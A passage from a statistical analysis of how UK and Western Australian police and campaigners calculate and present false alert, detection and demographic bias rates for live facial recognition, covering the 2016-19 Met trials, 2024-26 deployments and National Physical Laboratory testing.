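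The press treated the other 81% as errors. Thompson (2019) wrote in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Police Professional, a trade magazine) that the system regularly misidentified people whom officers then wrongly stopped. Davies (2019) reported in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* (ABC News) that 81% of the people flagged were innocent. But officers wrongly stopped only 14 of the 34 people who made up the 81%. They lost track of four and never approached the other 16. "Innocent" is also wrong for at least one of the 34, whom officers arrested in Soho for a different offence.

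Most of the unchecked alerts were probably false. In three of the 16 that officers rejected, the two pictures showed people of different sexes or ethnicities. But officers could also reject a correct match. In Romford, the control room dismissed an alert as not credible, but officers on the street, who had the pictures on handheld devices, stopped the person anyway. The match was correct, and they made an arrest. In Soho, an apparent age difference was persuading officers in the van that a match was wrong, but a colleague had already run out and stopped the man, who turned out to be wanted.

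So the control room rejected one of the eight confirmed matches and nearly rejected another, and a few of the 16 may also have been right. If the four people lost in the crowd were on the watchlist at the same rate as the people officers stopped, one or two of those four alerts were right, and the 81% falls to between 76% and 79%.

Fussey and Murray also tried the definition from the Cardiff University evaluation, which counts an alert as false only if an operator judges it wrong. By that definition, 16 of the 42 alerts were false, or 38%. This is the least useful of these figures because it counts all 14 mistaken stops as successes for the software.

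Big Brother Watch later quoted the 64% and said that Fussey had used a "similar methodology" to its own. But the group divides false alerts by all alerts, while the 64% is mistaken stops divided by all stops. The Essex figure closest to the group's method is 81%, so the group had quoted a number more favourable to the police.

### Officers and the threshold

Officers checked the alerts but missed many errors. Of the 26 alerts they accepted as credible, only eight were correct. At Stratford they accepted every alert they could act on, and all five people they stopped there had been misidentified. They first rejected an alert partway through the first day in Soho. At a briefing before the first Stratford trial, an officer had told colleagues that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

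A different match threshold might have helped more. The threshold was 0.55 in all six trials, and in all ten according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge. Fussey and Murray list the similarity score of each alert in Soho and Romford, so we can work out what a threshold of 0.60 would have done there.

| Soho and Romford | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.60 |
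|---|---|---|
| Alerts counted | 37 | 9 |
| Confirmed right | 8 | 6 |
| Mistaken stops | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts not confirmed as right | 29 (78%) | 3 (33%) |

The higher threshold would have lost two of the eight correct matches and prevented eight of the nine mistaken stops. These numbers are small, and two of the nine remaining alerts scored exactly 0.60 after rounding. Still, the link between score and reliability is much clearer than at the Champions League final, where alerts with higher scores were not noticeably more reliable.

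Even a correct match did not always justify a stop. The force compiled its watchlists by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date by the time of the trial. One of the eight people was the man in Romford whom the police no longer wanted. Another, in Soho, said the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist. Officers found that this person was wanted for malicious communications, a lesser offence. Both count as correct matches because the software recognised the right face.

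The force attacked the findings when the report came out, according to Thompson. It had seen a draft and chosen not to use its right of reply.

### The police figure of 0.1%

According to Mansfield's summary of the force's 2020 evaluation, the software detected about 72% of the people it should have and raised a false alert for about one face in 1,000. These figures are averages over four deployments with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. Only the Soho and Romford trials had lists of about that length, and the longest of those held 2,401 people, so the force presumably added other pictures for the test.

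If those are the right four trials, the police figure and the Essex figure are largely based on the same alerts. The four trials raised 40 alerts, and Big Brother Watch's table lists 32 of them as false. At one false alert per 1,000 faces, 32 false alerts would mean the cameras scanned about 32,000 faces. The same 32 are 80% of the 40 alerts, so an error rate of 0.1% of faces and one of 80% of alerts can both be correct.

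The number of faces is doubtful, though, because the total reported for all ten trials is only about 18,260. Even if all those faces had passed the cameras in Soho and Romford, 32 false alerts would be 0.18% of them. Across all ten trials, 140 false alerts would be 0.77%. Both rates are above the College of Policing's later limit of 1 in 1,000, whereas the official figure is right on it. The evaluation may have counted faces or false alerts in some other way, or the total of 18,260 may leave out some of the trials.

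The force's choice of trials also worked in its favour, just as Big Brother Watch's choice had helped the campaigners. The 0.1% is an average over Soho and Romford, so it leaves out the 95 false alerts at the 2017 Carnival. Leaving them out is reasonable because the force had since replaced the algorithm. But a reader who sees "Metropolitan Police trials, 2016 to 2019" next to 0.1% would naturally assume the Carnival was included.

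### The argument over what to divide by

Big Brother Watch divides by the number of alerts because it wants to know how far an alert can be trusted. This matters most to the people officers stop. In the six Essex trials, nearly two-thirds of the people stopped had been misidentified.

Fussey and Murray report the opposing view, held by others who have evaluated the technology, that false alerts should be divided by the number of faces scanned, which gives the risk that a passer-by is wrongly flagged. For a shopper in Soho who is not on any watchlist, that risk doesn't depend on how many wanted people the system correctly identified that day. The Metropolitan Police still divide by faces scanned, most recently for the false alert rate of 0.0003% in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

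Both sides have a point, but both figures can mislead. The campaigners' figure depends on how many wanted people happen to walk past. The police figure makes false alerts sound negligible, but at 0.1%, cameras that scan 100,000 people will raise about 100 of them.

Most passers-by would probably want to know the chance that an officer will wrongly stop them, which neither figure measures. Officers wrongly stopped nine people in Soho and Romford. If the cameras scanned 32,000 faces there, the risk was about 1 in 3,600, and if they scanned 18,260 it was about 1 in 2,000. This rate depends on the officers as well as the software, so it is a poor way to compare products but a reasonable way to judge an operation.

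Fussey and Murray did not try to settle the dispute, but they pointed out that any count of false alerts has to allow for the unreliability of the officers who decide which alerts are false.

### The people the cameras missed

None of the figures based on alerts can include misses, because misses leave no record. The police couldn't have counted misses in any other way either, because they didn't know which wanted people were there.

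The force dealt with this by adding a second, "blue" watchlist to each of the six trials that Fussey and Murray observed. It held pictures of police officers, technical staff and others involved in the trials, a small number of whom took part each time as volunteers for the technical evaluation. The 72% detection rate came from seeded volunteers like these.

If the software was equally good at recognising wanted people, about eleven of them walked past it in Soho and Romford, of whom it found eight and missed about three. In that case, the claim of 100% effectiveness at the Stratford briefing was far too high.

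Some legal scholars have nevertheless argued, for three main reasons, that the London and South Wales trials could not produce reliable evidence of the software's accuracy. In trials with real targets, the police cannot know which wanted people walked past unrecognised. Officers did not stop everyone who set off an alert, so the counts of right and wrong alerts are incomplete. And the police had to guess the ethnicity of the people flagged, so comparisons between groups are unreliable. These scholars prefer the approach of the German federal police, who tested three suppliers' systems at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. The first test used 312 volunteers carrying transmitters, so the testers knew when each volunteer was near a camera.

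The London volunteers partly answer the first objection, because the trials did measure misses, at least for people on the blue list. But the 72% probably overstates how well the software recognises wanted people. Police staff knew about the cameras and had no reason to avoid them, while some members of the public turned away or covered their faces. Mansfield also warns that software usually does better with recent photographs than with old ones. The force could easily take new pictures of its own staff, but some of its watchlist pictures were noticeably out of date.

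The number of volunteers was also small. If they made 50 walks in total, for example, chance could have moved the result by about twelve percentage points in either direction. So 72% is a rough estimate for cooperative people, and the rate for wanted people was probably lower.

The second objection is correct but less serious than it might seem. Identity checks confirmed nine wrong matches in Soho and Romford, and the highest possible count is about 32. If the cameras scanned 32,000 faces, the false alert rate was between 0.03% and 0.1%. That range is wide, but a force that counts every unchecked alert as false can be sure it isn't understating the rate. The share of alerts that were wrong is harder to report usefully, because the unchecked alerts mean it could be anywhere between 33% and 81% for the six Essex trials.

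The objection about ethnicity seems right, and a small group of police staff and technicians could not have made up for it.

The police have a reasonable case for testing on the street. Lindsey Chiswick, a Metropolitan Police director, says the vendor tests run by NIST, the US standards institute, are helpful but don't include operational scenarios, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. In April 2019, after the ten trials, the force held another with a watchlist of only volunteers. Its evaluators told Fussey and Murray that this had taught them little about policing. Their view is fair, because a test without real suspects can't show how officers handle a doubtful match in a hurry.

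But mixing tests with policing made the tests worse. The first Romford trial finished early because so many officers were busy with the arrests of people who had refused to walk past the cameras.

The National Physical Laboratory avoided most of these problems in the 2022 tests that Mansfield describes. Its volunteers walked through the crowds at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff. The police left them off the live watchlists so that officers would not stop them. The testers saved the video and later ran it against a separate watchlist that included the volunteers, so they could count every time the system missed one.

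## London since 2020: the "0.0003%" claim

On 31 October 2025 the Metropolitan Police published their first annual report on live face recognition, covering the year from 11 September 2024. The cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and the software raised 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. Officers made 962 arrests. In announcing the report, the police called 0.0003% an "exceptionally low false alert rate".

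The arithmetic is right. Ten false alerts out of 3,147,436 faces is 0.00032%, or about one in 315,000. Ten out of 2,077 alerts is 0.48%, or about one in 200. The software looked good by both measures in 2025. During the trials, it had looked good when the police divided false alerts by faces scanned, but terrible when campaigners divided them by total alerts.

Ten false alerts is still a small count, and another year with the same software and similar crowds could easily have produced six or fifteen. If false alerts occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for a count of ten runs from 4.8 to 18.4, so long-run averages in that range are reasonably compatible with what happened. As rates, that range is 0.00015% to 0.0006% of faces and 0.23% to 0.89% of alerts.

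Even the top of that range is far below the College of Policing's limit of 0.1% of faces. That limit would have allowed about 3,150 false alerts, more than the 2,067 correct alerts.

### Why false alerts became rare

The Metropolitan Police went back to Oxford Circus four times between February and September 2026. The cameras scanned about 152,000 faces and the software raised 38 alerts, none of which the force recorded as false. In February 2020, the software had raised seven false alerts from 8,600 faces. At that rate, it would have raised about 124 false alerts over the four days in 2026.

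The match threshold probably accounts for much of the difference. It was 0.55 in the trials, while the Metropolitan Police list 0.64 for every deployment in 2026. In the National Physical Laboratory's street test, a similar increase reduced the false alert rate from 1.15% to none observed. The software is also newer than in the trials, but the deployment records don't give its version, so they can't be used to separate its effect from the threshold's.

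Longer watchlists, by contrast, tend to increase false alerts. The longest list in the trials held 2,401 people, while the lists held about 16,800 in January 2026 and more than 18,700 at the Notting Hill Carnival in August. By the scaling rule, that growth alone would have multiplied false alerts by seven or eight. Measuring false alerts per comparison between two faces removes this effect. The software made roughly 80 billion comparisons between January and mid-October 2026, and about one in five billion led to a false alert. The rate at Oxford Circus in 2020 was one in nine million.

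The share of alerts that were wrong also fell because the cameras found listed people more often. In 2024–25 there was one correct alert for about every 1,500 faces, compared with one for 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus in 2020. South West Londoner reports that the share of wrong alerts fell by 99.36% between 2020 and 2025, from 87.5% to 0.56%. The share certainly fell, but the eight alerts in 2020 are too few to support a figure as precise as 99.36%.

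Cumulative figures don't show how much the share of false alerts has changed. Big Brother Watch has said that 85% of all the force's matches since it first used the technology were false. That could have been true while the early trials made up most of the record. The group counted 147 false alerts out of 158 up to February 2020. Adding only the alerts from the 2024–25 report and from 2026 brings the false share down to about 3%.

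As of 19 November 2026, the latest annual report listed by the Metropolitan Police was the 2025 one, but its deployment records cover 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October 2026. Those deployments involved about 4.65 million faces and produced 2,878 alerts, 17 of them false. False alerts were therefore 0.0004% of faces and 0.6% of alerts. Both rates are slightly worse than in 2024–25, but the differences are well within what chance could produce.

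### Confirmed and unconfirmed alerts

The records divide alerts into four columns: true confirmed, true unconfirmed, false confirmed and false unconfirmed. The table doesn't define these terms, but "confirmed" seems to mean that officers established who the person was, and "unconfirmed" that they formed an opinion without checking. The outcomes partly support this reading. In roughly half the rows with an unconfirmed alert, the arrests, other outcomes and cases of no action add up to the number of alerts excluding that one, as they would if nobody had spoken to the person.

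In 2026 there were 49 true unconfirmed alerts and no false unconfirmed ones, so whenever officers left an alert unresolved, the force counted it as true. Most of the 49 probably were true, given how rarely the software is now wrong. If all of them were false, there would have been 66 false alerts instead of 17, which is 2.3% of alerts and 0.0014% of faces. The force's general claim would still hold, but the actual rate would be almost four times the published one.

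Big Brother Watch complains that the force has counted some matches as true without stopping the person. That goes further than this column, and the records can't show how often it happened. About half the alerts in 2026 led to an arrest, which is strong evidence that the match was right. For the rest, outsiders have to rely on the force's classification. There may be no paperwork from the street to check it against because, according to a reply from the Mayor of London that Garbett quotes, police don't have to make a record when they stop and speak to someone.

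Some rows are wrong. At King's Cross on 16 May there were three alerts and three arrests, but all four columns contain zeros. At Uxbridge on 1 October there was one false alert among 12,308 faces, or 0.008%. The force recorded 0.00008%, apparently because somebody divided 1 by 12,308 and added a percent sign without multiplying by 100. The annual figure of 0.0003% doesn't contain that mistake, but it depends on the number of faces seen, which the 2026 records label as an estimate.

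A correct match can also lead to a stop that achieves little. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told the BBC, in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. She is right, since 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests (46%), but that doesn't mean the other alerts were errors. The watchlists include registered sex offenders and other people under court-imposed conditions, whom officers may stop just to check compliance.

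Garbett counts 925 people in 2025 whom officers stopped without taking further action, against 1,130 arrests. Counting only these two outcomes, nearly half the stops led to no action. She regards this as a drawback of the technology that the police ignore. The force might answer that checking whether a sex offender is obeying his conditions is useful even when he is. The false alert rate of 0.0003% doesn't help settle this disagreement, because nearly all of those 925 people were probably on the watchlist, so the alerts for them were correct.

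### No column for misses

The records don't count misses, which a force can measure only with seeded volunteers. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), forces should record the detection rate and the false alert rate and report both to the senior officer responsible. If the Metropolitan Police follow this guidance, they have detection figures that they leave out of their deployment table.

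In the laboratory's street test, the software detected volunteers on 79% of their walks at a threshold of 0.64. If it did equally well in police use in 2024–25, the 2,067 correct alerts came from about 2,600 passes by listed people, and the cameras missed about 550. The true number of misses is probably higher, because the volunteers had no reason to hide their faces.

For each person the software wrongly flagged that year, it may therefore have missed 50 or more people the police were looking for. That could still be a sensible compromise. The College warns forces not to focus too much on the detection rate, since raising it can produce more false alerts than officers can handle. But a force could raise its threshold again, miss many more wanted people and publish a figure even lower than 0.0003%.

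### The railway pilot

By June 2026, a British Transport Police pilot at some of London's busiest railway stations had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One false alert in 330,000 faces is a rate of 0.0003%, the same rate that the Metropolitan Police had advertised eight months earlier. As a share of alerts, however, the error rate was 100%. The campaign group called the figures "laughable".

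The two forces differed in how often they found anyone. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, scanning 330,000 faces would have produced about 217 correct alerts. The stations produced none, which bad luck can't explain. Even allowing for chance, their rate of correct alerts was probably below one in 110,000 faces, at least 70 times lower than on London's streets.

One possible reason is a low base rate. The Metropolitan Police use the technology in crime hotspots and search for more than 16,000 people, many of whom presumably live or spend time nearby. A main-line station is full of commuters and travellers from all over the country, and if few of them are on the watchlist, even excellent software will find almost nobody. Fraser Sampson, a specialist in biometrics and surveillance cameras, made much the same point in comments reported by the Russian newspaper Российская газета in *В Лондоне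 провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026). He said the result depends on the location, the time of day, who is on the watchlist and how likely those people are to be there.

A short watchlist would have the same effect, because fewer of the people passing would be on it. Big Brother Watch doesn't give the length of the list. Length alone could explain the result only if the list had fewer than about 250 people, assuming people on it were as likely to pass the cameras as those on the Metropolitan Police's lists. With a list that short, a false alert rate of 0.0003% would be much less impressive.

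The software may also have missed listed people who did pass, perhaps because the cameras were badly placed. The published counts would look the same either way. Seeded volunteers could have settled this and would have taken only a few officers' time.

Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the total had passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the cameras. The false alert rate fell from 0.0003% to 0.0002% because the police had scanned more people without finding any of those they wanted. The 18 deployments cost about £320,000, or nearly £18,000 each. The force extended the trial anyway, as it announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

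### Croydon and Western Australia

The Metropolitan Police's pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon had almost the same false alert rate as the railway pilot but the opposite result. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the force ran 24 operations with cameras on lampposts and similar structures along the high street. More than 470,000 people walked past, and there was one false alert, a rate of 0.0002%. Officers made 173 arrests, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. If each arrest followed a separate alert, fewer than 0.6% of the alerts were wrong.

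| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Share of faces | Correct alerts or arrests | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 10 | 0.0003% | 2,067 correct alerts | 0.48% |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 173 arrests | Under 0.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | None | 100% |

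The rates in the last two rows each depend on a single false alert, so they are much less certain than they look. When one event is observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. For the railway pilot, that gives a range from one false alert in 59,000 faces to one in 13 million. The rates therefore don't show that the two forces' systems were equally good at avoiding false alerts. The difference between 173 arrests and none is much harder to attribute to chance.

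The force also reported that crime in the Croydon area had fallen by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. Without figures for similar places that had no cameras, it is hard to say how much of the fall the cameras caused. The force has since decided to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

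The Croydon announcement also says that nobody "has ever been arrested as a result of a false alert". "Ever" is too strong, because in the 2018 Soho trials one false alert led to a stop, which led to an arrest for a different offence. The force could fairly say that the arrest was for a real offence, so whether the claim is true depends on what counts as "a result" of the alert.

Police in Western Australia used the same kind of figure in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, they had scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments over five months, with nine false alerts. They gave the error rate as 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputed how police calculated it, though nine divided by 1,380,882 is 0.00065%. The rate is about twice London's, but the difference could be chance, since there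 were only nine false alerts in Western Australia and ten in London.

A larger share of alerts were wrong than in London, though the published figures allow only an estimate. The alerts led to 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and ten welfare checks. If each of these came from a separate, correct alert, nine of the 287 alerts were wrong, or about 3%. If some of the sex offenders were also arrested, the share would be higher. At the Perth Royal Show, 15 alerts led to three arrests and seven contacts with sex offenders, which leaves as many as five alerts unexplained.

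### Eight of the ten

Eight of the ten people the software wrongly flagged in London in 2024–25 were Black. Chaggar called this "disturbing". The Metropolitan Police replied in the annual report that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant".

The passage that the BBC and Garbett quote doesn't specify a statistical test or a comparison group. Such a test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided if the software treated everyone alike. This probability depends on what share of the people at risk of a false alert were Black. The simplest version of the test treats each of the ten false alerts as an independent draw from the people at risk, which gives the binomial probabilities below.

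| Black people's share of those at risk | Chance of eight or more in ten |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% |
| 30% | 0.16% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when that chance is below 5%. On this test, the force's statement is correct only if Black people made up at least 49% of those at risk. A two-sided test, which also allows for an imbalance in the other direction, lowers the figure to about 44%.

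The crowds alone probably don't reach either level. Garbett found that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards where the white share of the population was below the London average. South West Londoner reports that almost half were in wards with a higher Black population than average. But a ward can be above average and still be far from half Black, and the people who pass a camera there are not just its residents. Westminster, for example, has had more deployments than any other borough and draws shoppers and tourists from elsewhere.

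The makeup of the watchlist might account for the difference. A false alert matches a passer-by to a stranger's picture, which is more likely when the two look alike. Suppose that 30% of passers-by and 70% of the people on the watchlist are Black. Suppose also that the software only ever confuses two Black people or two people who are not Black, and is equally likely to confuse either kind of pair. Each kind makes up 21% of all comparisons, so half the false alerts would involve Black people.

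These percentages are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. An investigator at Big Brother Watch told South West Londoner that the watchlist disproportionately targets ethnic minorities, and that this produces different outcomes regardless of the technology. The force blames imbalances in its alerts on deploying in crime hotspots, which often overlap with deprived areas. If either is right, the software could be equally accurate for every ethnic group in each comparison while Black passers-by still faced a higher risk of a wrongful stop. Telling these explanations apart would require the force to publish the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and an estimate of the crowds' make-up.

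The ten alerts may not have been independent either. They involved ten different passers-by, but a single watchlist picture could have caused several of them, as happened in South Wales. Suppose one picture caused three of the eight alerts involving Black people. Counting those three as one event changes the result from eight out of ten to six out of eight. If 40% of those at risk were Black, the chance of six or more out of eight would be 5.0%, compared with 1.2% for eight or more out of ten.

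So the force may be right that the imbalance was not significant, but it hasn't shown this. Even if it is right, that is weak evidence that the system is fair. Suppose Black people were 40% of those at risk of a false alert, and the software was twice as likely to flag each of them wrongly. A test based on ten false alerts would detect that bias only about one time in eight. Adding the 17 false alerts from 2026 would help, but the deployment records don't give those people's ethnicity. The force also cites independent laboratory testing, but Fussey objects in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* that the testing's conclusions are based on seven false matches.

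### The High Court ruling of 2026

Big Brother Watch and Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to protect young people from knife crime, challenged the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition in the High Court. The software had wrongly flagged Thompson outside London Bridge station in February 2024. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents.

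The Metropolitan Police won a judicial review over its use of live facial recognition in 2026. According to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court concluded that the force's policy complies with human rights law and contains clear, precise and effective safeguards. South Wales Police had lost on much the same question in the Bridges case.

The force's announcement presents this ruling alongside its accuracy figures. Mark Rowley, the commissioner, said that the technology was "highly accurate", with just 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year, and that the judgment showed accuracy had been "part of the design from the beginning". The announcement doesn't say that the court measured or endorsed a false alert rate. It reports a conclusion about the policy, which could be clear and lawful even if the software made many more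 mistakes.

Rowley stressed that none of the 12 false alerts had led to an arrest. The force had said in its 2024–25 report that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Thompson's half-hour stop happened several months before that reporting year began, so those figures don't include it.

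## How the threshold decided whether police software counted as biased

In their 2025 annual report, quoted in Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police say independent testing found their live system "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender". The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, did that testing on NEC's software and later tested two other products for the police. All three produced more false matches for Black volunteers than for white ones at low thresholds, but no false matches at high enough thresholds. Whether the laboratory called a product fair therefore depended on the threshold and, for live use, on the length of the watchlist.

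### How the laboratory tested

About 400 volunteers took part in the laboratory's street test at five police deployments in July and August 2022. Most came from agencies that supply actors and extras, and the rest were police cadets under 18. The testers asked each volunteer to make about ten walks wearing a barcoded badge, which staff scanned on each walk. That gave about 4,000 walks by people whose age, sex and ethnicity the testers knew.

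The testers replayed the saved video twice. They put the volunteers on the watchlist for the first run, to count misses, and left them off for the second, to count false alerts. The second watchlist held only "filler" images, about 180,000 police custody photographs of some 116,000 other people, so any alert for a volunteer was false. The testers ignored alerts for members of the public because nobody knew which of those were correct.

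The filler images included about 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white men and women. No police watchlist had that balance, and in 2022 none held 10,000 images. The laboratory wanted a long list so that the test would produce enough errors to compare groups. With 10,000 images, NEC's software at its default threshold would probably have produced no more than one false alert in total. The testers used the scaling rule to estimate the error rates for shorter lists.

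Mansfield set out three ways for software to count as "equitable": there is no difference between groups, the difference is too small to be statistically significant, or it is too small to matter in practice. The second causes the most trouble, since a difference can fail to reach significance just because the test recorded very few errors.

### NEC's software, 2023

The table shows how many volunteers had at least one false alert against the full filler list. The 0.60 row uses the looser face filter, which gave the 89% detection rate and a false alert rate of about 1 in 6,000 for a list of 10,000 images.

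| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| Share of all walks | 26% | 29% | 45% |

Mansfield reports in the summary that a significant imbalance starts to appear at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, but the body of the report gives a p-value only for 0.56. The counts at 0.58 are still convincing, because if every walk had carried the same risk of being flagged, the chance that none of the 15 people flagged would be white is about 1 in 8,000.

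The same calculation casts doubt on Mansfield's finding of no significant imbalance at 0.60. The chance that none of the seven people would be white is 1.5%, well below the usual 5% cut-off. Singling out white volunteers after seeing the results makes a low figure more likely, but comparing all three groups at once still gives about 2%. Seven people are too few to settle the matter, but the same pattern is unmistakable at 0.58, so it would be odd to treat the software as neutral at 0.60 and biased at 0.58.

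Detection rates raised a similar problem. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everyone else on 90%. The p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 cut-off for significance, so the laboratory judged detection equitable across sex and ethnicity. A p-value of 0.049 would have been almost the same evidence, but it would have counted as significant.

Some differences between groups had little to do with how the software handles faces. It recognised volunteers under 21 on 84% of their walks, significantly less often than older volunteers. But most of the under-21s were cadets who had all come on the most crowded day, when shorter people were hidden behind taller ones. That day the detection rate was 77% for volunteers below 170 cm and 91% for those above.

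Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher where possible. The Metropolitan Police chose 0.64, which Biometric Update mistakenly reports as the laboratory's recommendation. Mansfield also warned that if settings allow more false alerts, these will probably fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people.

The police summary left out that warning. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) said there were settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance". That is accurate, but the summary didn't name those settings or say that the software had failed at others.

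It also reported no demographic variation in retrospective searches. The laboratory's searches had ranked the right picture first every time, for every group. But those searches used no threshold, so the result doesn't show who would be wrongly matched when the right face was missing from the pictures searched. Mansfield's scores give some idea of that. For 17 volunteers, a stranger's picture scored 0.56 or more against one of their photographs, and 11 of the 17 were Black.

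The Metropolitan Police's word "balanced" has a similar weakness. The force now uses a threshold of 0.64, and the test produced no false alerts at that setting. That is good evidence that false alerts are rare, but it can't show how they would be distributed among demographic groups when they occur. Eight of the ten people the force wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black.

### Corsight's software, 2026

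The National Physical Laboratory reused the 2022 video to test Corsight's Apollo 4, which has its own scale of similarity scores. The rates below are for the full list of 180,000 images.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alerts (people affected) | False alert rate, everyone | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 (27) | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0.00% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 (10) | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0.00% |
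| 55 | 89.3% | 7 (3) | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 (1) | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 (0) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At a threshold of 50, the difference between groups was statistically significant. The rates imply that 16 of the 21 false alerts were for Black women, who made up 15% of the volunteers. To decide whether the difference mattered in practice, the laboratory used the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000. It judged the software not equitable if the group with the highest false alert rate was above that limit.

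Using the worst-affected group was sensible because an average can hide a problem. With 18,000 images and a threshold of 50, the expected rate was 1 in 1,900 for all volunteers, comfortably within the limit, but 1 in 375 for Black women.

| Threshold | Black women, 18,000 images | Black women, 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 375: not equitable | 1 in 3,700: equitable |
| 45 | 1 in 200: not equitable | 1 in 2,000: equitable |
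| 40 | 1 in 98: not equitable | 1 in 980: not equitable |

At a threshold of 50, cutting the list from 18,000 images to 1,800 changed the software's result from fail to pass. The shorter list did not make the software more even-handed, because the scaling rule divides every group's false alert rate by ten and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. "Equitable" here means that false alerts are rare enough for every group, which is a reasonable standard for a woman who walks past the cameras once but less reassuring over a year. If a force with the shorter list scanned Black women 100,000 times, it could expect about 27 false alerts, compared with hardly any from the same number of scans of white women.

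The limit also turns uncertain estimates into a definite pass or fail. At 40 with the short list, the software failed at 1 in 980 and would have passed at 1 in 1,001. The standard error was more than a fifth of the estimate, so chance could easily have changed the result.

A force should check the length of its own list before adopting a threshold from another deployment. On a list as long as London's, Apollo 4 would fail at a threshold of 50 and pass at 55. By March 2026 Essex Police had paused live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

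### "Not significant" and "no difference"

At a threshold of 55, the software set off seven false alerts, on three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The group rates imply that five of the seven were for the woman, on half of her ten walks. The laboratory said these were too few to reveal any variation between groups. The software still passed, because the laboratory's criteria count a difference as equitable if it isn't statistically significant.

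A test this small would miss even a large bias most of the time. Suppose the software were five times as likely to wrongly flag a Black person as anyone else. Black people were 28% of the volunteers, so on average they would be about two-thirds of the people flagged. With only three people flagged, the result would be statistically significant on a simple test only if all three were Black. That would happen about 29% of the time, so the software would pass the other 71% of the time.

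This rule also rewards testers for testing fewer people. With 40 volunteers instead of 400, almost any product would pass, because there would be too few errors for a difference to reach significance. An equivalence test avoids this problem. The testers decide beforehand how large a difference they could tolerate, and the software passes only if the data rule out anything larger. At 55, such a test would have been inconclusive.

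Black women's rate at a threshold of 55 depends entirely on one volunteer. With 18,000 images it was 1 in 1,200, which the laboratory could point out is within the College's limit. Without that volunteer it would have been zero, and with a second woman like her it would have been about 1 in 600, well over the limit.

The results with no false alerts need similar care. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent walks is (1−p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives p of about 3/n, so zero false alerts in 4,000 walks is compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 1,300 on the full list. For a list of 18,000 images, the upper limit is about 1 in 13,000. The laboratory's table gives "< 1 in 20,000" for Apollo 4 at 63, a lower rate than the data can guarantee.

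The lack of false alerts at a threshold of 63 was also partly luck. According to the laboratory, raising Apollo 4's threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alert rate. There were two false alerts at 60, so about one would be expected at 63. When the expected number is one, there will be none about a third of the time.

Even the limit of 1 in 1,300 is too optimistic, because walks by the same person aren't independent. Somebody who resembles a stranger's custody photograph on the first walk will probably still resemble it on the tenth. If all of a person's walks turned out the same way, the test would have 401 observations instead of 4,000, and the limit would be about 1 in 130 on the full list. For the 60 Black women alone it would be about 1 in 20, or 1 in 200 with 18,000 images, which is above the College's limit. The true limits are somewhere between these and the ones that assume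 independence, since the woman with five false alerts also walked past five times without setting one off.

None of this means that Apollo 4 is biased at a threshold of 63, or NEC's software at 0.64. A high threshold protects everyone by making false alerts rare, which is a good reason to use one, but the remaining false alerts may still fall unequally on different groups.

### The national police database

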